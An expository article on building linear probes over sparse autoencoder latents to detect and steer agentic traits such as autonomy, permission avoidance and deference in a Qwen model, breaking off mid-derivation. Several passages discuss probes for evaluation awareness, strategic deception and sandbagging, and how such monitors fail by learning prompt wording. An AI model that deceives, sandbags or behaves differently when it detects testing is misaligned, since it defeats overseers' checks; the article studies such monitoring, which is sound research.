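# Linear probes on sparse autoencoder latents as detectors of agentic behavioural traits

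## Probes, sparse autoencoders and agentic traits

A linear probe on sparse autoencoder latents is a small statistical model that predicts how a language model will behave from numbers inside the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first rewrites the network's internal state as a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of these latents. Agents are language models that can run code, search the web or write files, and that work through a task in several steps. Researchers hope to use such probes to detect an agent's inclinations, such as a tendency to go ahead without permission, and to use the probes' weights to change them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) carries out the whole procedure for five such inclinations in a single model.

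### The residual stream and the probe

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Every layer computes an output from that vector and adds it back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum of the token's starting vector and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. Some layers also copy information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the model in Yap's study, has 40 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token.

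Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole 2,048-dimensional space, rotate the matrices of every layer to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 917, to mean anything by itself. If the stream holds a usable trace of "about to ask the user", it more plausibly lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

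A linear probe measures how far an activation (the vector at one token and one layer) lies along one such direction. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, which gives the dot product w · h, and adds a constant, the bias:

score = w · h + b

Suppose the stream had three numbers instead of 2,048, and a probe for "acts without asking" had weights w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and bias b = 0.1. For the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. For h = (0.5, 1, 1), it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2. If acting is labelled 1 and asking 0, with a cut-off at 0.5, the probe predicts that the agent acts in the first case and asks in the second. The experimenter fits w and b to examples with known labels, without changing the language model.

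### What the autoencoder adds

The 2,048 weights of a probe on the raw stream can't be interpreted, because the coordinates they belong to have no meaning of their own. Single neurons inside the layers are hardly easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if few concepts occur at the same time.

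An SAE is meant to undo the overlap. It has more latents than the stream has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of latents could add up to the same activation. Sparsity narrows the choice by requiring the SAE to rebuild each activation from a small number of latents. Researchers hope that this constraint leads each latent to represent one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a request for permission.

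In Yap's version, with the bias shortened to b, the SAE consists of two equations:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The first is the encoder. It subtracts a learned centre b from the activation x and takes the dot product of what remains with each row of the matrix W_enc, which yields one number per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second equation is the decoder. The matrix W_dec has one row per latent, and each row is a direction in the residual stream; the decoder scales the row of every active latent by that latent's value, adds the rows together and puts b back. (Yap's text gives the columns of W_dec unit length, but in a matrix of the stated shape the latents' directions are the rows.)

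With four latents and k = 2, encoder dot products of 0.3, 2.1, −0.8 and 1.4 give the code z = (0, 2.1, 0, 1.4). The reconstruction x̂ is then 2.1 times the second decoder row plus 1.4 times the fourth, plus b. Training adjusts both matrices until x̂ is close to x over a very large number of activations. This training uses no labels, so it doesn't single out autonomy or caution. Yap's SAEs have 8,192 or 16,384 latents and allow between 64 and 128 of them to be active at a token. The most common configuration allows 64 of 16,384, or 0.4%.

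*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a training objective that penalised the total size of the latents, so sparsity depended on the weight of the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later proposed the TopK rule as a refinement because it fixes the number of active latents directly.

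Cunningham and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes latents readable. They had a language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it, then predict the latent's activity on other texts from the description alone. In the early layers of a small model, SAE latents scored well above directions found by standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 one of the older methods did about as well, and in the final layer the improvement was minimal. They note that the automatic scoring may partly explain this, because late latents are often easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. This caveat matters for agentic traits because most of Yap's probes for them use layers in the middle of the network.

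Each latent has an encoder direction, the row of W_enc that the SAE uses to read the latent from the stream, and a decoder direction, the row of W_dec that it writes back. The two can differ because the decoder directions of different latents can overlap, so a good detector for one latent is tilted away from its neighbours. Suppose two latents in a two-dimensional stream have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first latent along its own decoder direction would also pick up 0.6 of the second whenever the second was active. Reading along (1, −0.75) avoids this, because the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

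It is less certain how far the encoder and decoder directions differ in practice. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular). But he trained his SAE on activations from inside a layer of a one-layer model, not on a residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two directions to be equal, partly because they expected them to be nearly equal anyway. They saw no harm from this on residual-stream data, but some on activations from inside the layers. Yap's SAEs have separate encoder and decoder matrices, so a probe on their latents reads the residual stream along encoder directions, while any vector Yap builds from the decoder pushes the stream along decoder directions.

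### Five agentic traits

An agentic behavioural trait is a stable tendency in how a model acts with tools over several steps. For example, a trait is whatever makes a model search the web across many different tasks, rather than any single search. Yap gave the model five tools (run code, search the web, read a file, write a file, ask the user) and studied five traits, each split into three sub-behaviours. The situations in the table are illustrative and don't come from the study.

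| Trait | Sub-behaviours in Yap's scheme | A situation in which it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | decision independence, action initiation, permission avoidance | A user wants "a chart of the sales data". The agent picks a chart type and draws it, or first asks which type. |
| Tool-use eagerness | tool reach, proactive information gathering, tool diversity | A user asks which version of a software library is current. The agent searches the web, or answers from memory. |
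| Persistence | retry willingness, strategy variation, escalation reluctance | A script crashes. The agent tries a second and a third repair, or reports the failure. |
| Risk calibration | approach novelty, scope expansion, uncertainty tolerance | A user reports one bug. The agent rewrites the module in an untried way, or changes a single line. |
| Deference | instruction literalness, challenge avoidance, suggestion restraint | A user orders a statistical test that does not suit the data. The agent runs it without comment, or objects. |

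The name "risk calibration" is a little misleading because it suggests judging risks correctly, whereas the three sub-behaviours describe an appetite for risk, so a high score means boldness. Deference, as defined, is more than low autonomy, since an agent can follow a bad instruction to the letter without asking the user any questions. Other traits are harder to tell apart. For example, permission avoidance (part of autonomy) and escalation reluctance (part of persistence) both mean not going back to the user. Whether the five names correspond to five separate things inside a model has to be tested empirically.

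### Steering, and three measures

Steering changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering multiplier, which sets the size of the shift. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. With x = (1, 1, 1), v = (0.5, 0, −1) and α = 2, the new activation is (2, 1, −1). Every later layer computes from this shifted vector, but the model's weights do not change.

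R² and AUROC both measure how well a probe predicts. R² is the share of the variance in the labels that the probe's predictions account for. If four examples have labels 1, 1, 0, 0 and the probe gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, the squared errors add up to 0.26, compared with 1.0 for always guessing the average, so R² is 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. In the same example, both positives score above both negatives, so AUROC is 1. It would fall to 0.75 if one of the four positive–negative pairs were in the wrong order. The two numbers are not comparable, because R² falls when predictions miss the exact values 0 and 1, while AUROC depends only on the ranking.

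The usual measure of the effect of steering is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If steered agents average 2 tool calls per task and unsteered agents average 1, with a standard deviation of 1.25 in both groups, d is 0.8, which is a large effect by convention.

### Where the parts came from

All three techniques have forerunners in work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of networks that recognise images. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, even though the training objective applied only to the final output. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take measurements throughout a network without affecting it. They also warned that a probe with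 too many inputs may simply memorise its training examples, which is also a risk when the inputs are thousands of latents.

Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, running a separate optimisation for each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other and added the scaled difference to the residual stream during later runs. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which used linear probes to find the parts of a model that separate true from false statements and then shifted those parts towards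 truth. Yun and colleagues had already broken residual streams down into sparse combinations of directions in 2021, using a method related to SAEs. The SAE papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues followed in the autumn of 2023, and by mid-2024 Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Early successes with steering are weak evidence about agents, because topic and sentiment are easier targets than a disposition that has to hold over several tool calls.

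### Three questions about a probe on latents

The first step is to check whether the probe detects the trait or only the wording of the prompts. If an experimenter writes one set of prompts to bring out boldness and another to bring out caution, the probe may learn the difference in wording and achieve just as good an R².

An SAE's latents are a function of the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Alain and Bengio make the same point about successive layers of a network. An SAE can make information easier for a linear probe to use or for a person to read, but it can also lose some in the reconstruction. Optimism about SAEs has declined. According to a popular survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams that applied SAEs to the same model reported different results, and SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as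 lie detection.

The third question is whether the probe's direction causes the behaviour. Activations can vary with boldness along a direction that no later layer uses when the model chooses its next action, just as a thermometer reading predicts whether people wear coats, but warming the thermometer by hand won't make anyone take a coat off. Only an intervention such as steering can test whether the direction is causal, and a failed intervention is inconclusive because the push may have been too weak, too strong or in the wrong layer.

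### SAEs that anyone can download

Work of this kind needs access to a model's activations, which in practice means a model with public weights, and an SAE trained on that model. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides 14 groups of SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with one SAE for every layer. Each SAE has roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at each token. According to the team's announcement on Alibaba Cloud, the training data was half a billion tokens from the models' pretraining text. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for browsing latents, includes the set for Qwen3.5-27B. Yap also released the nine SAEs from the agent study. Their code is in a repository called "qwenscope", which is separate from *Qwen-Scope*.

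Community members have trained SAEs for newer models. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, on Hugging Face, covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, with each SAE trained on 110 million tokens of coding text. Yap trained on 200 million tokens of chat and synthetic tool-use conversations, which are closer to an agent's usual input.

*Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for the 35-billion-parameter model that Yap studied, but they were trained on its base version, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of its seven models, only Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs trained on the instruction-following version. Anyone probing an agent built on one of the other six would first have to check that an SAE trained on the base model still reconstructs the agent's activations well.

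## Building a trait probe: labels, latents and weights

Yap avoided this mismatch by training nine SAEs on the same model that later ran as an agent. Building a probe on them takes four steps: write pairs of prompts, one calling for a trait strongly and the other weakly, run the model on them, encode the activations with an SAE, and fit a weight to each latent with a routine regression. The meaning of the probe's output depends mostly on the prompts, and work on similar probes suggests that these are easy to get wrong.

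### Nine SAEs at four depths

The model's 40 layers form ten blocks of four. Each block has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which store earlier text in a fixed-size running summary, followed by one ordinary attention layer, which can access every earlier token directly. Yap trained SAEs on the residual stream at both kinds of layer and at four depths. An extra SAE at layer 21, in the same block as layers 22 and 23, controlled for position within a block.

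| Depth | Layer | Kind of layer | Latents | Active per token (k) | Probes that use this SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | DeltaNet | 8,192 | 128 | none |
| Early | 7 | attention | 8,192 | 128 | none |
| Early-middle | 14 | DeltaNet | 16,384 | 96 | none |
| Early-middle | 15 | attention | 16,384 | 96 | deference |
| Middle (control) | 21 | DeltaNet | 16,384 | 64 | tool-use eagerness, risk calibration |
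| Middle | 22 | DeltaNet | 16,384 | 64 | autonomy |
| Middle | 23 | attention | 16,384 | 64 | persistence |
| Late | 34 | DeltaNet | 16,384 | 64 | none |
| Late | 35 | attention | 16,384 | 64 | none |

SAE training tends to leave some latents that never activate. Every 5,000 steps, Yap revived these latents by training them to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE had missed. The probes for four of the five traits use layers 21 to 23, and two of them use the SAE that Yap had added as a control.

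### The prompt pairs

For each trait, Yap generated pairs of prompts, each with a HIGH prompt meant to bring the trait out strongly and a LOW prompt meant to suppress it. The main set has 800 pairs, or 160 per trait, made from ten templates with four variations each across four task domains (coding, research, communication and data analysis). Another 720 pairs target the fifteen sub-behaviours. If Yap spread them evenly, there are 48 per sub-behaviour, or 144 per trait.

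The paper prints none of these prompts, so this example pair for autonomy is invented. Both prompts include the same sales file and request a finished chart. The HIGH prompt adds "use your own judgement on the details", while the LOW prompt adds "check with me before you decide anything".

Yap ran the model on each prompt without letting it write a reply, and recorded the activation at the last token for all nine SAEs. Using a single position keeps prompt length from directly affecting the result. If both prompts end in the same token, such as a full stop, the activations there can differ only because earlier layers copied information about the preceding text to that position.

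### Scoring the latents and picking an SAE

Yap next computed a Trait Association Score (TAS) for every latent j in every SAE:

TAS_j = (mean of z_j on HIGH prompts − mean of z_j on LOW prompts) / standard deviation of (z_j on HIGH − z_j on LOW)

The standard deviation in the denominator runs over the differences within pairs. Suppose a latent takes these values on five invented pairs:

| Pair | HIGH | LOW | Difference |
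|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the latent's TAS is 2.0. Comparing within pairs cancels out the effect of anything the two prompts share, such as the topic of sales data, as long as it raises the latent equally in both.

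The score depends more on the consistency of a difference than on its size. A latent that differs by 10 in one pair and by 0 in the other four has the same mean difference of 2.0, but its standard deviation is about 4.5, so its TAS is only 0.45. A latent that responds weakly to a stock phrase in the HIGH templates might have differences of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Its mean difference is only 0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.07, so its TAS is 4.2. Because prompts generated from templates repeat many phrases, a latent that responds weakly but consistently to a phrase can outrank one that responds strongly to the trait.

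For each trait, Yap averaged the absolute TAS over all latents of each SAE and chose the SAE with the highest average. This can favour a layer where thousands of latents shift a little over one where a few shift a lot, because a single latent with a score of 2 adds only about 0.0001 to an average over 16,384 latents.

The formula gives 0/0 for latents that stay at zero on every prompt, and Yap does not say how to count them. If they count as zero, the average should favour the two early SAEs, where 1.6% of latents are active at each token, compared with 0.4% in the middle and late ones. But neither early SAE was selected for any trait, so the preference for middle layers is probably not a by-product of the SAEs' different sizes.

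### Fitting more weights than there are examples

The probe itself is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Apart from the bias, it minimises

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

X has one row per prompt and one column per latent, and y holds the labels, 1 for HIGH and 0 for LOW. The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors and the second is λ times the sum of squared weights. Yap tried λ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the value with the best R² on held-out pairs.

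Each trait has 608 examples (304 pairs) if the fit used both sets of prompts, or 320 if it used only the main set. Yap does not specify which. All the chosen SAEs have 16,384 latents, so there are about 27 or 51 weights per example, and plain least squares has infinitely many solutions. Unless some examples duplicate others, many of these solutions would reproduce every training label exactly even if Yap had assigned the labels at random, so a good fit to the training examples is not evidence that the probe detects the trait.

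The penalty singles out one solution:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

With 608 examples, XXᵀ is a 608 × 608 table of dot products between the examples' codes. Multiplying the inverse by the labels gives one coefficient per example, and multiplying Xᵀ by those coefficients gives w, which is therefore always a weighted sum of the training codes. A latent that did not activate on any training prompt gets a weight of exactly zero, even if it might be relevant when the model acts as an agent.

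The effect of ridge also depends on how much the training examples vary in a given direction of latent space. If their squared values along a principal direction add up to s², ridge multiplies the least-squares weight for that direction by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, the factor is 0.99 for s² = 1,000 and 0.09 for s² = 1. The penalty therefore protects the probe against quirks of individual prompts, which produce small variations, but not against a phrase that recurs in half the prompts, because ridge barely shrinks the weights for such large, systematic variations.

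### The labels record the prompt

A label of 1 means that the model read a HIGH prompt. The model never acted on these prompts during training, so we don't know what it would have done. A prompt that says "use your own judgement" has the label 1 even if the model would have asked the user anyway.

Such a probe could pick up at least three things. It could detect the wording of the instruction, its meaning (the model's representation of a user who wants to be left alone), or the model's disposition to go ahead, which is the trait the probe is named for. All three occur together in the training prompts. In use they don't always, for example when an agent receives a neutral request and has to decide for itself whether to ask.

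*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls two labels perfectly aliased when they agree on every training example, so the fit cannot reveal which of them the probe measures. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore match only on ally trials. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model by reward until it played the game well, then fitted a probe for the true bit on ally trials alone. On rival trials, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. It ranked nearly every pair of examples with different true bits in the wrong order, as a probe for the prescribed answer would.

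The activations still contained the truth, since a probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu does not attribute the whole gain to separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may only have read a retained copy of it.

Testing the probe on held-out examples of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with an instruction to deceive rivals, and both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the probe fitted on the prompt variant under test had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe fitted on a reference variant had an AUROC of 0.986. By analogy, a high R² on held-out HIGH and LOW prompts would not show what an autonomy probe does when the wording and the disposition disagree.

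### How far wording alone can go

Much of the evidence on wording comes from attempts to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual method contrasts test prompts with ordinary requests, which tend to differ in format as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two. She trained the first probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's last-token activations for standard benchmark questions and casual user requests. When a language model rewrote the user requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the test prompts in conversational form as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

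Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The error rate on the rewritten user requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe classified every conversational test prompt correctly. These results are encouraging but may overstate how well the method works. The conversational "tests" are opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the held-out examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt belongs to.

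In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text byte-identical and changed only the framing around it. Six framings announced a test and six suggested ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël computed a direction as the mean difference in activations between the two framings. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but for directions from different pairs it was only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, and nearly all the rest was specific to the wording of the test framing or the ordinary-use framing.

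Noël also checked the 400 prompts on which researchers usually score these probes. A classifier given only which of 725 words occurred in each prompt separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than word choice, though the result doesn't prove that probes on activations use the same words. Probes for malicious requests seem to have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they mostly learned the phrasing and structure of instructions, along with trigger words.

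Yap's ten templates per trait seem better than a single framing, though the number of independent wordings may be much closer to ten than to 160. In Noël's experiment, one task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly (cosine 0.99), so more tasks in the same framing added almost nothing. But with another group's contrast prompts, whose surface form varied from item to item, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14. Yap's prompts could be closer to either case, depending on how much the four variations of each template differ.

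Devbunova, Noël and Jayabahu all worked with raw activations, so their numbers may not carry over to SAE latents. But I see no reason to expect latents to avoid the problem. If an SAE had a latent for multiple-choice layout or for a polite request, the shortcut would be available to the probe in a single column.

Prompt labels can still produce useful probes. Jayabahu cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception absent from their training data. Those tests used behaviour that no instruction had spelled out, and a trait probe needs the same kind of test.

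### Labels taken from behaviour

Labels can instead come from what an agent does. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on SAE latents to predict whether the next step of a task needs a tool. Their labels come from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains agent transcripts with a reference action for each step. If that action is a tool call, the step counts as needing a tool. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B read each transcript up to the decision. The probes predicted the label correctly for 75.3% of held-out steps with GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% with Gemma 3 27B.

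These labels record the actions in the transcript rather than those of the model reading it. When Tatsat and Shater let GPT-OSS choose its own actions, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe still flagged about 75.5% of these omissions. In the main test, the probe had caught 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool, or 74%. The samples differ, but the similar rates suggest that the probe's output hardly depends on whether the model is about to make the call. The probe is therefore a sensible alarm for missed calls, the use that Tatsat and Shater propose, but it would be a poor measure of tool-use eagerness, which should score low when the model is about to skip the tool.

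To probe for a disposition, the experimenter would have to run the probed model itself on neutrally worded scenarios, record whether it asks the user, and pair that outcome with the activation just before the decision. Running the same prompt many times gives the probe no new inputs, because the activation at the prompt's last token is the same each time. If the model asks in seven runs out of ten, the natural label for that activation is 0.7.

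Such labels take far more compute to produce than Yap's, since every example requires several rollouts, and a model that nearly always asks yields few examples of acting alone. A probe trained on them can also still learn shortcuts. If the model asks more often in email tasks than in coding tasks, the probe can predict asking from the topic. Balancing the outcomes within each type of task would help, as would testing the probe on types of task it has never seen.

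The source of the labels seems to matter more for some behaviours than for others. Papernotes, in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, summarises a comparison of four kinds of training data: natural responses of the probed model, responses under an incentive to show the behaviour, responses to a prompt that calls for it, and data that did not come from the model. Probes for behaviours that are evident in the text generalised robustly. Probes for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were much more sensitive to a change of domain. Yap's data is closest to the prompted kind, except that it contains no responses. A tool call is visible in a transcript, but a disposition to avoid asking permission may be more like deception, sycophancy and sandbagging.

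### Which latents to keep

Ridge gives nearly every active latent some weight. The lasso uses an L1 penalty, which replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values and sets most weights to exactly zero. To see why, suppose a probe has a single latent. Its squared values over the examples add up to 1, and its products with the labels add up to c, so plain least squares gives it the weight c. With λ = 1, ridge halves this weight, while the lasso moves it toward zero by 0.5 and sets it to zero if c is between −0.5 and 0.5. For c = 0.8, the ridge and lasso weights are 0.4 and 0.3. For c = 0.4, they are 0.2 and 0, so the lasso drops the latent.

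The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties in a proportion set by hand or by cross-validation. A cruder approach is to score each latent separately by how much it differs between the classes, keep the top few hundred, and fit weights only to those. Yap's TAS could be used as the score, although Yap used it only to choose the SAE.

| Method | What happens to the latents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
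| Ridge over all latents (Yap) | Nearly every active latent keeps a weight | A long list that nobody can read in full |
| Lasso | Most weights become exactly zero | Among near-duplicates, the choice is almost arbitrary |
| Elastic net | Many zeros, but related latents can stay together | Two settings to tune |
| Top k by class difference | The experimenter discards all others before the fit | Misses latents that help only in combination |

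The drawback in the last row can be serious. For example, latent A might respond to both boldness and code, while latent B responds only to code. On bold coding prompts, A is 2 and B is 1; on other bold prompts, A is 1 and B is 0. Both are 1 on cautious coding prompts and 0 on other cautious prompts. A − B identifies boldness perfectly, but a ranking by class difference would discard B because its average is the same in both classes.

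Tatsat and Shater combined the approaches. They ranked latents by class separation, then fitted a lasso to 200 latents for GPT-OSS's tool-need probe and an elastic net to 2,000 for Gemma's. Because this selection uses the labels, it must be done using only the training data for the test score to be valid.

### Reading and editing a probe with 82 latents

One example of a sparse probe detects the concept of AI and computers from SAE latents of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Its builder wrote 64 pairs of sentences, one of which contrasts language models generating text with authors writing novels by hand. The builder kept the 2,000 latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted an elastic net. Cross-validation led to a pure L1 penalty, which left nonzero weights on 82 of the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents.

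The probe classified all training sentences correctly and 88.5% of the validation sentences. The reported precision and recall fit a validation set of 26 sentences, with 23 correct, which would put the true accuracy anywhere between about 70% and 98%. Here are some of the weights, with automatic descriptions of the latents:

| Latent | Weight | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 10996 | +0.047 | innovation and technology development |
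| 1085 | +0.026 | software architecture and frameworks |
| 6475 | +0.013 | artificial intelligence and its applications |
| 7895 | +0.009 | trains and railways |
| 10168 | −0.021 | the terms "Blas" and "laser" |
| 11485 | −0.016 | fortune cookies and superstitions |
| 4432 | −0.016 | relationships and emotional complexities |

If latent 10996 has a value of 10, it adds 0.47 to the score. The weights alone don't rank the latents by importance, because a latent with a small weight can contribute more than the others if its values are usually large. The latent for artificial intelligence ranks twelfth by weight.

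Several entries make sense given the training sentences, which contrast machines with people and traditional crafts. The fortune cookie latent is harder to explain. Its description may be wrong, since descriptions usually rest on the texts that activate a latent most, and this one may respond to something else at lower values. It may also have separated a few of the 128 sentences by chance, so the lasso kept it.

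Someone who distrusts the fortune-cookie entry can delete it or reverse its sign, which is impossible with a probe on the raw residual stream. The other 81 weights were fitted with that entry included, so it is safer to refit them after deleting it. However, 26 sentences are too few to show whether the edit helped. Editing also can't add a latent that the SAE lacks. The same builder failed to make a probe that distinguishes American from Chinese cars, apparently because the SAE had no latents for the difference.

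Probes for agents also include latents with no obvious link to the trait. The strongest latents in Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe for GPT-OSS have labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". For Gemma, one of the top five covers common words and punctuation. These latents may reflect the topic of the request, since requests for current figures often need a tool. A second probe, which predicts how risky the next tool call is, has more convincing latents. Gemma's top five all concern passwords, logins and accounts. However, Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels partly by keywords and counted authentication as high-risk, so the latents may reflect little more than the labelling rule.

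### How concentrated the trait directions are

A few latents dominate Yap's ridge probes, though the probes do not narrow the latents down to a short list. Yap reports how many latents it takes to account for a given share of each vector's squared norm, the sum of its squared entries.

| Trait | Latents for 50% | Latents for 80% | Latents for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 147 | 315 |
| Deference | 70 | 216 | 453 |
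| Persistence | 77 | 227 | 439 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 257 | 529 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 113 | 316 | 595 |

Yap calls all five directions extremely sparse, since 48 latents are 0.3% of 16,384 and 113 are 0.7%. But any latent that never activated has zero weight by construction, so a better denominator is the number of latents that were active on at least one prompt. Yap does not report that number. It could be far smaller than 16,384, because only 64 latents (96 for deference) are active at the last token of each prompt, and prompts from the same template probably share many of them.

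Squaring also exaggerates concentration. With weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the largest has 56% of the squared norm but only 38% of the total weight. Even if all the weights were drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest eighth would account for half the squared norm, and reaching 95% would take about 4.5 times as many weights. In Yap's table this ratio ranges from 5.3 for tool-use eagerness to 6.6 for autonomy. If the shares come from squared probe weights, the trait directions are more concentrated than random weights, but not dramatically. The more concentrated probes are not consistently more accurate either. The persistence probe is the least accurate of the five (R² of 0.56) but needs fewer latents than the tool-use eagerness probe (0.79).

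### Why single weights are hard to interpret

When latents are correlated, the penalty determines how the probe divides weight among them. For example, if a latent's squared values sum to 10 and its products with the labels also sum to 10, ridge with λ = 1 gives it a weight of 10/11, or 0.91. If the SAE has two identical copies of this latent, each gets 10/21, or 0.48. With ten copies, each gets 0.10, and all of them might drop off a list of top latents even though together they predict as well as before. The lasso can instead put all the weight on one copy. Its penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the copies, so which one it keeps can depend on a detail of the software.

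Latents in an SAE are unlikely to be exact copies of each other, but a concept may be split over several similar ones, such as one for asking permission to run code and another for asking permission to send an email. An autonomy probe would then divide its weight among them according to how often each topic occurs in the prompts. The sign of a weight can also be misleading. In the earlier example with boldness and code, B has no association with caution, but it gets a weight of −1 to cancel the part of A that responds to code.

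Tatsat and Shater's ablation test gives an idea of how widely a probe can spread its weight. They set the top latents to zero and recomputed the probe's prediction. Removing ten latents reversed 4 of 10 decisions with GPT-OSS, but removing 200 reversed only 1 of 10 with Gemma. Ten decisions are very few, and the two probes started with different numbers of latents, but reading Gemma's top five latents would clearly reveal little about what drives its probe's predictions.

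Interpreting groups of related latents is therefore safer than interpreting single ones, but it requires knowing what the latents respond to. Yap lists the top latents for each direction but did not examine which texts activate them most, and acknowledges this as a limitation. The 48 latents behind half of the autonomy direction may respond to questions of permission in many different wordings, or to the stock phrases of ten templates. Anyone with a large collection of agent transcripts could use the released SAEs to find the passages that most activate each of the 48.

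## SAE latents compared with raw activations

Researchers can search transcripts for those 48 latents only because Yap's probe uses SAE latents. Detection alone doesn't require an SAE, since the same ridge regression can be fitted to the 2,048 numbers of the raw activation. Training an SAE takes hundreds of millions of tokens, so it matters whether latents make a probe more accurate or only easier to inspect.

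### What the encoder could add

In the best case, one SAE latent represents exactly what the experimenter wants to detect, such as "about to ask permission". The probe then needs only one large weight, and a few examples might be enough to find it. A probe on raw activations has to estimate 2,048 weights from the same examples. Restricting the SAE probe to 16 or 128 latents also makes it less able to memorise the training set, though Yap's ridge fit kept all 16,384.

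However, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a probe on its latents can't use information the encoder dropped. The SAE may also not represent the concept at all, as probably happened with the American and Chinese cars.

Some algebra shows where the gains and losses can arise. Before ReLU and TopK, the encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activations a = W_enc(x − b). A probe with weights w on these numbers gives

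w · a = w · W_enc(x − b) = (W_encᵀw) · (x − b)

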